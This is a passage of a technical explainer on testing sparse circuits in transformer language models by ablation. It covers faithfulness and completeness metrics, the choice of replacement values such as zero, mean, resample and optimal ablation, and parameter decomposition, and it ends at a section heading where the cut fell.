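# Testing sparse circuits in language models by ablation

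## What a circuit is and how removing parts tests it

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes those probabilities using millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the model predicts a large body of text well, but it does not reveal how the finished model works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this by finding out what the parts of a trained model do.

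A sparse circuit is a small set of a model's parts, sometimes with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour, such as picking the right name at the end of a sentence. They test the proposal by ablation, which means they remove parts, run the model again on the same text, and measure how much the output changes.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for every token position. Each later part of the model reads the total and adds its output to it.

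The work happens in layers, and each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). One layer changes the stream like this:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position, and the weights sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the values and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

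*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an example with two attention heads. In the example, a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley", which the model splits into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and has now reached "Mr D" again. At the first "urs", a previous-token head has already recorded that the token before it was "D". At the new "D", an induction head uses this record to attend to "urs" and makes the model more likely to predict "urs" next. These two heads and the link between them form a very small but complete circuit.

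An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives each token's probability.

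The stream is a sum, so removing a part means subtracting its contribution from the total and possibly putting something else in its place. Every later part then computes from the altered stream.

### What counts as one part

In this report, a component is any part of a model that researchers can remove on its own. The coarsest components in common use are attention heads and whole MLP layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and circuit researchers still use as a test bed, has twelve layers with twelve heads each. *MechRL* (2026), which searches for circuits automatically, therefore treats it as a graph of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Some studies divide the model more finely and treat the same head at two token positions as two components.

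Neurons and learned features are much smaller units. Researchers get features by training a separate small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it stands for something a person can name, such as "plural subject". The rewriting is imperfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that their autoencoders missed between 1 and 15% of the variance in the vectors, and they allowed the remainder into their circuits as extra components.

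How small a circuit looks depends on this choice of unit. On subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The parents"), Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 features to account for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a small research model, but around 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study from the research lab Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) pointed out that earlier comparisons had taken their neurons from the output of the MLP, after its second matrix. When they used the values between the two matrices instead, their circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. With a better method of ranking neurons as well, about 200 were enough for near-perfect scores on the same kind of task. A count of parts therefore means little without the unit, and a circuit of 26 heads is not obviously a smaller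 explanation than one of 200 neurons.

A circuit can also include edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures the size of every kind of circuit in edges. It counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as the corresponding fraction of them.

### A worked case: the indirect object

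Most of the vocabulary for testing circuits goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

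The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 attention heads and works roughly as follows. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. A few heads fit this description less well. Two "negative name movers" make the model less likely to output the name they attend to, and several backup heads contribute little unless the name movers are removed.

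Wang and colleagues run a circuit C on an input x by ablating every component outside the circuit. They define the circuit's output, C(x), as the model's output under this ablation. Ablating a head means replacing the vector it adds to the residual stream. The replacement may be zero, the head's average output, or its output on some other input, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat zero and average values as special cases of activation patching, which means overwriting part of a model's internal state during a run.

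"Everything outside the circuit" covers only the components the researchers chose to consider. Wang and colleagues removed only attention heads and left all the MLPs running. They had found that GPT-2 small still did the task well without any one MLP layer except the first, but failed when they removed every MLP layer after the first. Their 26 heads therefore describe what attention does when the MLPs are working.

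### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation can test whether a set of components is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient. The necessity test removes the set from the otherwise intact model to see what is lost, and the sufficiency test removes everything else to see what survives. In the indirect-object task, the necessity test removes the 26 heads from GPT-2 small and checks whether "Mary" still scores higher than "John". The sufficiency test keeps those 26 and removes the other heads.

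The necessity and sufficiency tests often disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a toy case in which two components, A and B, feed a third that produces the answer. If the third component needs a signal from both A and B (a logical AND), removing either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary but neither is sufficient alone. If a signal from either one is enough (a logical OR), removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other still provides the signal. Testing them one at a time therefore makes both look useless. A proposed circuit that includes A but leaves out B also passes the sufficiency test, even though the real model uses both.

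A large loss in the necessity test does not by itself show that a circuit is specific to its task, because some components support almost everything a model does, and removing them harms other tasks too. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore also removes the circuit while the model performs its other tasks, and counts only the damage to the circuit's own task that exceeds the damage to the others. Random sets of components are another useful comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and all 75 outperform every random set.

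### Measuring the change in output

A model outputs a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, and a test has to reduce these probabilities to one number. Four measures are common, all expressed in nats because they use natural logarithms.

The *logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes, it equals the log-odds between the two answers:

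logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln( p(Mary) / p(John) )

GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the indirect-object task is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and it assigns the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of sentences. But its average probability for the right name is only 49%. Most of the remaining probability goes to tokens that are neither of the two names, which the logit difference does not include.

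The *log-probability* of the right answer, ln p(Mary), does take them into account, because the probabilities of all tokens sum to one.

*Cross-entropy* is the average of −ln p(actual next token) over a body of ordinary text, so lower is better. Researchers use it when they care about prediction in general rather than a specific behaviour. At a cross-entropy of 2.71 nats, the model typically gives the true next token a probability of about 1 in 15.

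*KL divergence* compares two whole distributions. If p is the full model's distribution over next tokens and q is the distribution after ablation, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) × ln( p(token) / q(token) )

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

These measures can disagree about the same ablation. Suppose the intact model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to "Mary", 0.10 to "John" and 0.40 to everything else, and the ablation changes these to 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70. "Mary" is five times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference stays at 1.61 and shows no effect. But the log-probability of "Mary" falls by 0.69 nats, and cross-entropy on this sentence rises by the same amount. The KL divergence, treating "everything else" as a single token, is 0.35 + 0.07 − 0.22 ≈ 0.19 nats. Whether the removed component mattered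 depends on whether the question is which of the two names the model prefers or how likely it is to predict either name.

Plain probability, without the logarithm, cannot exceed 1, so it changes less and less as the model becomes certain. If the right name already has a probability of 0.990 against a single rival, removing a head that pushes against that name might raise the logit difference by 1 nat but the probability only to 0.996. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probability can fail to detect such opposing components. Its experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL also show that the choice of measure changes which token positions look important.

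KL divergence has a different limitation. It measures how much ablation changes the model's output distribution, but not whether the model gets better or worse at the task.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A raw logit difference of 3.3 for a circuit is hard to judge without knowing what the full model scores and what a model with nothing left in it would score. Marks and colleagues therefore put the sufficiency test on a fixed scale. Let m stand for the chosen measure, averaged over the test inputs. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit running with everything else ablated, and ∅ for the empty circuit, in which every component under study is ablated. The faithfulness score is

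(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model on this measure. The subtraction matters because an empty circuit may still do something. Marks and colleagues note that when the replacement values are average outputs, the empty circuit retains information about the kind of task, though not about the particular sentence.

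The matching completeness score puts the necessity test on the same scale. Here M∖C is the full model with the circuit removed:

(m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal completeness score is 0, because removing a circuit that contains everything the model uses for the task should leave the model with no ability to do it. The name can be confusing, since a low completeness score indicates a complete circuit.

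Take an invented example in which m is the logit difference.

| What is left running | m (nats) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model M | 4.00 | (4.00 − 0.50) / 3.50 | 1.00 |
| Empty circuit ∅ | 0.50 | (0.50 − 0.50) / 3.50 | 0.00 |
| Circuit C alone | 3.30 | (3.30 − 0.50) / 3.50 | 0.80 (faithfulness) |
| Model without C | 0.85 | (0.85 − 0.50) / 3.50 | 0.10 (completeness) |
| C without two opposing heads | 4.70 | (4.70 − 0.50) / 3.50 | 1.20 (faithfulness) |

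The circuit recovers 80% of what the model adds over the empty baseline, and the model without the circuit keeps 10%. Some papers report the necessity test as the share lost rather than the share kept. *Slaying the Hydra* uses a measure called "kill", which is the effect of removing the circuit divided by the effect of removing every candidate component. In this example it would be 0.90, one minus the completeness score.

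The last row of the table shows how a score can exceed 1. The circuit contained two heads that push towards the wrong answer, much like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Without them, the remaining heads give a larger logit difference than the full model. The score is calculated correctly, but the smaller circuit does better at the task only because it omits something the model does.

A circuit can do better than the whole model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how models of three to four billion parameters learn from examples in the prompt to label sentences with arbitrary words. Gao and Gao kept 189 named heads at the final position of the prompt and replaced the outputs of all the other heads there. The circuit alone outperformed the intact model, scoring +0.89 and +1.26 nats for two kinds of label, while a random set of heads scored −0.64 and −0.98.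 Many of the late heads outside the circuit had been pushing the model away from the right label, so removing them helped.

Whether such a result is a success depends on what faithfulness means, and Mueller and colleagues found that researchers used the word for two different goals. Some want to find the components that make the model good at a task, so they consider 1.2 better than 1.0. Others want to find every component with a real influence, helpful or harmful, so they consider 1.2 as far from ideal as 0.8. *MIB* therefore reports two figures, both computed over circuits of many sizes. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, where higher is better. The second is the area between that curve and the line at 1, where zero is ideal. The second figure is more relevant for a circuit meant to explain how a model works.

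### The original criteria, and minimality

Wang and colleagues had introduced faithfulness, completeness and minimality together, but they defined two of them differently from the scores above. They measured faithfulness as the plain gap between the average logit differences of the model and the circuit, |m(M) − m(C)|, so 0 was best. Their circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56. This 13% gap is the source of the often-repeated statement that the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. That percentage equals the later faithfulness score only if the empty circuit's logit difference is zero.

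Their completeness test was much more demanding than a single removal. For every subset K of the circuit C, removing K from C and from the full model M should leave about the same performance m, so |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| should always be small. This test can catch the OR case, in which the model runs two duplicate pathways and the proposed circuit contains only one. The circuit appears complete until K is that whole pathway. Removing K then leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model can still use the duplicate.

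A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and the full model. A greedy search, which built K one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. This well-known circuit was therefore incomplete by their own standard. Wang and colleagues also assembled a cruder circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers. It was more faithful than the 26-head version, with a logit difference within about 0.1 of the full model's, and they saw how much it lacked only when they removed further heads.

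*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how later researchers moved away from this test. Sampling too few subsets gives an unreliable result, so many now remove the circuit once and measure what remains. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it is a weaker test, and two papers that both report "completeness" may have measured quite different things.

Minimality asks whether the circuit contains passengers. Removing each component in turn would be the obvious check, but it fails for heads that duplicate one another, since no single one is missed. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed a component v to prove its worth after the removal of some other set K. The component counts as needed if there is a K for which

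|m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)|

is large. Every head in their circuit passed with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, a low bar that some heads cleared only narrowly.

A circuit that passes such a check may not be the smallest possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality. A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. A locally minimal circuit breaks if any single component is removed, though removing several together may still leave a working circuit, as can happen when two components cancel each other out. A circuit is cardinally minimal if no smaller working circuit exists. Few studies of real models try to find a cardinally minimal circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of components, and Mueller and colleagues treat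 minimality as part of circuit size.

Researchers still routinely use the 2022 criteria. Arora and colleagues score their neuron circuits with the normalised faithfulness and completeness formulas. They apply these to the logit difference between singular and plural verbs, using 40 held-out sentence pairs for each of four sentence types. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Wang and colleagues for its criteria but measures faithfulness as a KL divergence, where lower is better, and minimality as the fraction of edges kept. Gao and Gao discuss all three criteria and concede that they do not establish the third, minimality. Removing any single head from their main model, Qwen3-4B, worsens performance by no more than 0.14 nats, and they did not run the conditional test that Wang and colleagues used for duplicated heads. They describe populations of heads instead of a minimal set.

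### Cutting the weights themselves into pieces

Heads and neurons are divisions of a transformer's architecture, but a single computation may be spread over several of them. Parameter decomposition instead splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, then looks for the ones the model needs on a given input.

The simple matrices have rank one, meaning each is the product of a column vector U and a row vector V. Multiplying an input by such a matrix scales U by the dot product of V and the input, which measures how strongly the input points along V. With V = (1, 0) and U = (2, 3), the input (5, 7) gives 5 × (2, 3) = (10, 15), and the 7 has no influence because the second entry of V is 0. Each rank-one matrix is called a subcomponent. The original matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, and they add up to it apart from a small remainder.

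*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives every subcomponent a causal importance, g, a number between 0 and 1 that varies by input. It predicts how much of the subcomponent can be removed without changing the model's output. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove all or any part of the subcomponent, and if g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. Measuring g directly for every subcomponent would take far too long, so a small auxiliary network learns to predict it.

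Removal here is a matter of degree. A mask multiplies each subcomponent by a number from 0 (gone) to 1 (untouched), and the causal importance sets the lowest value the mask may take:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r, with r anywhere from 0 to 1

A subcomponent with g = 0.3 can therefore have any mask between 0.3 and 1. One training penalty pushes the importances down, so that the method marks as many subcomponents as possible as removable. An opposing penalty applies to any change in the model's output under masks that the importances permit, whether the procedure draws those masks at random or searches for the most damaging ones.

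*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied an extended version of the method to a small but complete language model. The team trained a transformer with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters on ordinary text, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these were "alive", meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. At any one token position, about 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero, roughly 2% of those alive, and 92 of those 205 were in the last layer.

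The reconstruction is good but not exact. The original model has a cross-entropy of 2.71 nats, and the subcomponents reach 2.72 when all of them are left at full strength. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero at each position and removed the rest completely, cross-entropy rose to 2.94, which is 0.23 nats above the original model. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

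The model uses those 205 subcomponents for whatever it is predicting at that position, and it uses a different set at the next position. Bushnaq and colleagues get a circuit for a single behaviour, such as choosing "his" or "her" to match an earlier name, by pruning further and keeping only the subcomponents needed for that prediction.

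## What is put in place of a removed part

The replacement value is what researchers substitute for an ablated component's output. The choice of value can determine whether the component looks essential or useless.

### Four replacement values

Write a(x) for a component's output on an input x. Most of the debate concerns four ways to replace it.

*Zero ablation* replaces a(x) with 0. It shows the effect of removing everything the component contributes, including any constant amount it adds on every input. However, *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that if a component rarely outputs zero, a zero can act as a strong and unusual signal to the parts that read it.

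*Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over a reference dataset. This keeps whatever is constant across the dataset and removes whatever varies, so the test shows whether the behaviour depends on that variation.

*Resample ablation* replaces the component's output with a(x′), its output on another input x′. This input may be drawn at random or closely matched to the original, such as the same sentence with different names. The test shows whether it matters which input the component has processed. Activation patching, described in the previous section, is the same operation when it uses values from another input.

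*Optimal ablation* puts in one constant, a\*, which is the same for every input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define it as the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's output and the original output

Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. This shows how well the rest of the model could do without any information from the component about the particular input. There is no formula for this constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks.

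An invented example shows how much these can differ. A head outputs a single number, which is 4 on three of four equally common inputs and 8 on the fourth. One later neuron subtracts this number from 6 and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The neuron's normal outputs are therefore 2, 2, 2 and 0. The damage from an ablation is the average squared change in these outputs.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Neuron's output | Squared change on the four inputs | Average |
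|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 16, 16, 16, 36 | 21 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 4 (three times in four) or 8 | 2 or 0 | 1, 1, 1, 3 (expected) | 1.5 |
| Optimal | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 2.25 | 0.75 |

Zero ablation makes the head look 28 times as important as optimal ablation does, mostly because 0 is far from any value the head outputs. The mean does slightly worse than the optimal constant because the neuron's response bends at 6. Li and Janson show that the mean would be the optimal constant if everything after the component were linear and the loss were squared error, but real transformers are far from linear.

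### The inputs behind the mean

A description of mean ablation is complete only if it names the reference dataset. If the researchers in the example had averaged the head's output over ordinary text and gotten 7, the neuron would output 0 on every input, and the damage would be 3 instead of 1.

For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over the same sentence templates filled with three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name should come next, but not which name occurred twice. An average over web text would also lose much of the information about the template and act more like zero ablation.

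Researchers must also decide whether to average at each token position separately. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) does so over a large set of arithmetic problems separate from the test problems. Separate averages can leak information when prompts differ in length. No other prompt reaches the last position of the longest one, so the "mean" there is that prompt's own value. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

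A 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, shows how much the choice of replacement can affect the result. An independent researcher had found a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to repeated words, and wanted to know which attention head in layer 12 drives it. Zero-ablating head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%. Mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%, and with mean-ablation no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%.

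The researcher concluded that the apparent link between head 3 and the feature had disappeared. That may be right, but the mean came from the same kind of sequences as the test, all of which contained a repeat. If head 3 sends much the same "this is a repeat" signal on all of them, its mean includes that signal, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Taking the mean over ordinary text instead would help distinguish these explanations. The result also covers only one layer of one model.

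### Nodes, edges and token positions

A component's output usually goes to many later components. *Node ablation* replaces it for all of them. *Edge ablation* replaces it only in the input to one chosen component, while the others still receive the real value.

The difference between node and edge ablation matters when a circuit specifies connections as well as components. Suppose a circuit contains heads A, B and C, with connections from A to B and from B to C. Node ablation of everything outside the circuit leaves all three heads running, along with the direct connection from A to C, which isn't part of the circuit. The test then runs a larger circuit than the one specified, which makes it easier to pass than it should be. Edge ablation also removes the connection from A to C.

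Causal scrubbing replaces values along single paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Researchers can also choose whether to keep a head running at every position or only at the positions assigned to it in the circuit. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the duplicate-token heads are assigned to the second "John" and the name movers to the end of the sentence. Keeping heads only at their assigned positions tests more of the proposed circuit, because it also tests where each head works.

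### How far the scores move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) carried out the main study of these choices, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They identified six: the size of the components; whether to ablate nodes, edges or paths; the replacement value; the token positions; whether to ablate the circuit or everything else; and whether to run a normal input and insert corrupted values or run a corrupted input and restore normal values. No two of the seven earlier papers they compared had made the same six choices.

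They then retested three published circuits. For the indirect-object circuit, they recalculated the 87% score that Wang and colleagues had obtained with node ablation, mean values and specific token positions. Miller and colleagues found that:

- Edge ablation gave much higher scores than node ablation. With specific token positions, the setting closest to the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, the median was well over 100%.
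- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating at every token position, without regard to the positions in the circuit, also lowered the scores.
- The score rose steadily with the number of prompts behind the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.
- Sentences that name the two people in one order scored consistently higher than sentences that name them in the other.

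Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then expressed the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher results. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 4, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.5, or 80%, but the average of the ratios is (200% + 50%) / 2, or 125%.

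This example also shows how a circuit can look faithful on average without matching the model on any single prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The docstring circuit fills in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. It belongs to a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. When its discoverers resampled all the heads outside the circuit, at all positions, it got 58% of prompts right, against 56% for the full model. Miller and colleagues found that an edge-level test made the circuit look much worse with resampling and much better with means. Scores fell sharply when Miller and colleagues kept the circuit's heads and edges only at the positions its discoverers had specified,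 which suggests that important computation happens at other positions.

The third circuit recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia-2.8B. The choice between mean and resampled values changed the result greatly. Under resampling, the circuit got 0% right, worse than the 33% expected from guessing, because each replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so promoted a wrong answer. A fully mean-ablated model was not pushed toward a wrong answer in this way and scored about 33%. Miller and colleagues add that this does not refute the original work, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

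### What later studies found

Later results confirm that the choices matter, though in some experiments they matter very little.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected its circuits using resample ablation and then retested some of them with mean ablation. Under mean ablation, accuracy fell to 0.00 for docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used zero ablation to compare removing nodes with removing edges. In models with at least 410 million parameters, accuracy was 35–90% after node ablation and at most 0.5% after edge ablation.

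The replacement value also changed one of that paper's findings. Under resampling, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on the band of inputs they came from. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation and was no longer significant under mean ablation. A floor effect could explain part of this, since the larger models could do almost nothing under zero ablation.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested circuits in five models on six tasks, replacing their activations once with zeros and once with means. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, and the paper's conclusions held under both. The methods agreed less closely for circuits of neurons. With one way of selecting neurons, the measured necessity of the circuits in two Llama models was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation, but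 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found complete agreement in a narrower case, a model that had learned from examples to give sums that are one too high. Ablating the relevant heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every problem, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each problem. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), zero and mean ablation agreed closely for operations on two strings but not for operations on one.

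How much of the model researchers ablate may explain much of this pattern. Li and Subramani removed a circuit and left most of the model running. A faithfulness test on a small circuit keeps the circuit and replaces nearly everything else, so errors in the replacement values can add up. *Circuit Condensation* reports that sensitivity seems to increase with the number of ablated edges.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the replacement value also affects tests of single heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit by ablating heads one at a time and ranking them. It scored each ranking by the probability that a true backup head comes above another head, so 0.5 is chance. The score ranged from 0.60 with zeros to 0.75 with means. A ranking based on what each head does after other heads are removed scored between 0.94 and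 0.97 with every replacement value. A better test can therefore make the replacement value matter much less.

A high score under zero ablation can also be misleading. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a set of heads in a Llama model that, with everything else set to zero, scored higher than the proposed circuit on several languages. But removing that set from the full model did much less harm than removing the circuit. The set's high score may have come from redundancy, or from the absence of heads that normally interfere.

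### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts does not determine a correct circuit until someone also specifies the ablation and the measure. This goes further than saying that results are sensitive to those choices.

Tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a known program by a tool called Tracr show clearly how the choice of replacement affects the result, because the correct circuit is known. One of these models outputs, at every position, the share of characters so far that are "x". It has a connection from the input to an attention head that carries only information about token positions. Because this information is the same for every input, resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, and the circuit works without the connection. The circuit does need the connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

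An earlier study graded three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, even though all three used or approximated resampling, and they appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and graded all three against the resample-ablation circuit, which all three recovered perfectly.

The same applies to the indirect object. If the circuit should include whatever makes the model expect a name, zero ablation is appropriate. If the expectation of a name is taken as given, and the circuit only has to pick the right name, Miller and colleagues recommend mean ablation.

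A reader of the paper replied that there is a correct ablation if the question is clear enough. Zero ablation is the right choice for learning how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. To learn how the circuit performs under typical activity elsewhere in the model, one should ideally run it with many resampled values and average the outputs. Mean ablation approximates this with less computation, because it averages the values first and runs the model once. In the example above, the neuron's average output under resampling is 1.5, but its output at the average value is 1.

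One of the paper's authors agreed and said this was the paper's point. The two positions are compatible, since both require researchers to state the question before choosing the method. But the question has to be very specific. "Does this circuit pick the right name?" leaves open whether the rest of the model should be uninformative or should be processing another sentence. Researchers have not settled this in practice either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, uses means partly because patching made good scores too easy to get, whereas resampling gave lower scores in most of the tests by Miller and colleagues.

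### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson think one replacement is best, at least for measuring how important a component is. They define importance as the gap between the full model's performance and the best performance the model could have achieved without the component.

The argument depends on separating two kinds of damage. *Deletion* removes information the model needs. *Spoofing* inserts information that is wrong or conflicts with what other components provide. Suppose a model has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information is deleted, a sensible output assigns 50% to each answer, which has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original. If the component instead outputs its value for the other input, the model assigns all probability to the wrong answer and the KL divergence is infinite. The 0% score on the sports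 task is a real case of spoofing.

Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model depends on the component, so the aim is to keep spoofing as low as possible. Li and Janson prove that no replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. The damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage from each value it might take, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best single value. The optimal constant also reveals nothing about the input, so they conclude that any damage above the optimal level must be spoofing.

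This extra damage was large in GPT-2 small. Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP layer in turn on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. For circuits of 1,000 edges, the loss under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

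The main objection to optimal ablation is that it fits new numbers to the task as well as removing a part. In GPT-2 small, the constants have 64 numbers for each head and 768 for each MLP layer, or 18,432 in total, and more if they vary by position. Engineers do something similar when they prune a network and train a bias term to make up for the missing part. When the search for a circuit trains the constants at the same time, as Li and Janson's does, a good score reflects both the circuit and the constants.

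The constants are the same for every prompt, so they cannot indicate whether the right answer is "Mary" or "John". But they can make the model more likely to predict a name, or cancel a push towards some other kind of word, and the original model had to compute those things. Li and Janson accept that their method may not remove all spoofing, since every possible value may give the model some information.

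Li and Janson found that, under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under the older methods, even smaller optimised circuits had a loss 84–85% lower than the hand-found circuit. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the older methods made a good circuit look worse than it is. But the constants fitted in optimal ablation could also be compensating for what a circuit lacks, which would make good and mediocre circuits look more alike. Giving random circuits their own fitted constants and testing them on new prompts would help to decide between these explanations.

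Optimal ablation is therefore well suited to testing whether a task needs a component's input-specific information, but less suited to showing that a circuit works on its own.

### Removing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition might seem to avoid this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues remove part of a weight matrix and let the model compute the resulting activations, without choosing a replacement for any of them. They write that their method works on parameters and so "avoids the need to choose a baseline in activation space".

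However, the method still uses a baseline, which is always zero. A mask m scales a subcomponent's contribution from (V · x) U to m (V · x) U, where x is the input. Full removal sets m to zero, so the output is the same as under zero ablation of that contribution.

The choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference for a subcomponent that is inactive on most text, because its average contribution is close to zero, but it can make a large difference for one that is always active. In the earlier example with V = (1, 0) and U = (2, 3), suppose the first entry of x is about 5 on every input. The subcomponent then always adds about (10, 15). Zero ablation removes this contribution, while mean ablation replaces it with nearly the same value.

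Bushnaq and colleagues appear to have found a real case. Given the text "< u , v", their model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing ">". In their circuit for this prediction, they ablated all but one of the subcomponents that carry layer 3's attention output, and the probability fell only to 0.498. The one they kept was L3.Attn.o:806, which they describe as a "bias", and removing it essentially destroys the prediction.

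They think this is probably because the subcomponent is central to setting the typical size of activations, rather than because it does anything sophisticated. This is plausible because the model rescales the residual stream by its overall size before each later part uses it, so removing a large, steady contribution could disturb everything downstream. If so, L3.Attn.o:806 is necessary in the sense that zero ablation measures, but it may carry little information about brackets. Replacing its contribution with the average would test this. A small effect would mean that the model depends on the average contribution, and a large one would mean that the variation around it matters too.

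The method is partly defensible because its training also covers partial removal. If a subcomponent passes, reducing its contribution to any level between normal and zero has little effect. But that range may not include the average. For example, if a subcomponent's activation is usually about 5 but is 1 on some input, masks can set it anywhere from 0 to 1, but not to 5.

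## Removing a part from the full model or from the sparse circuit

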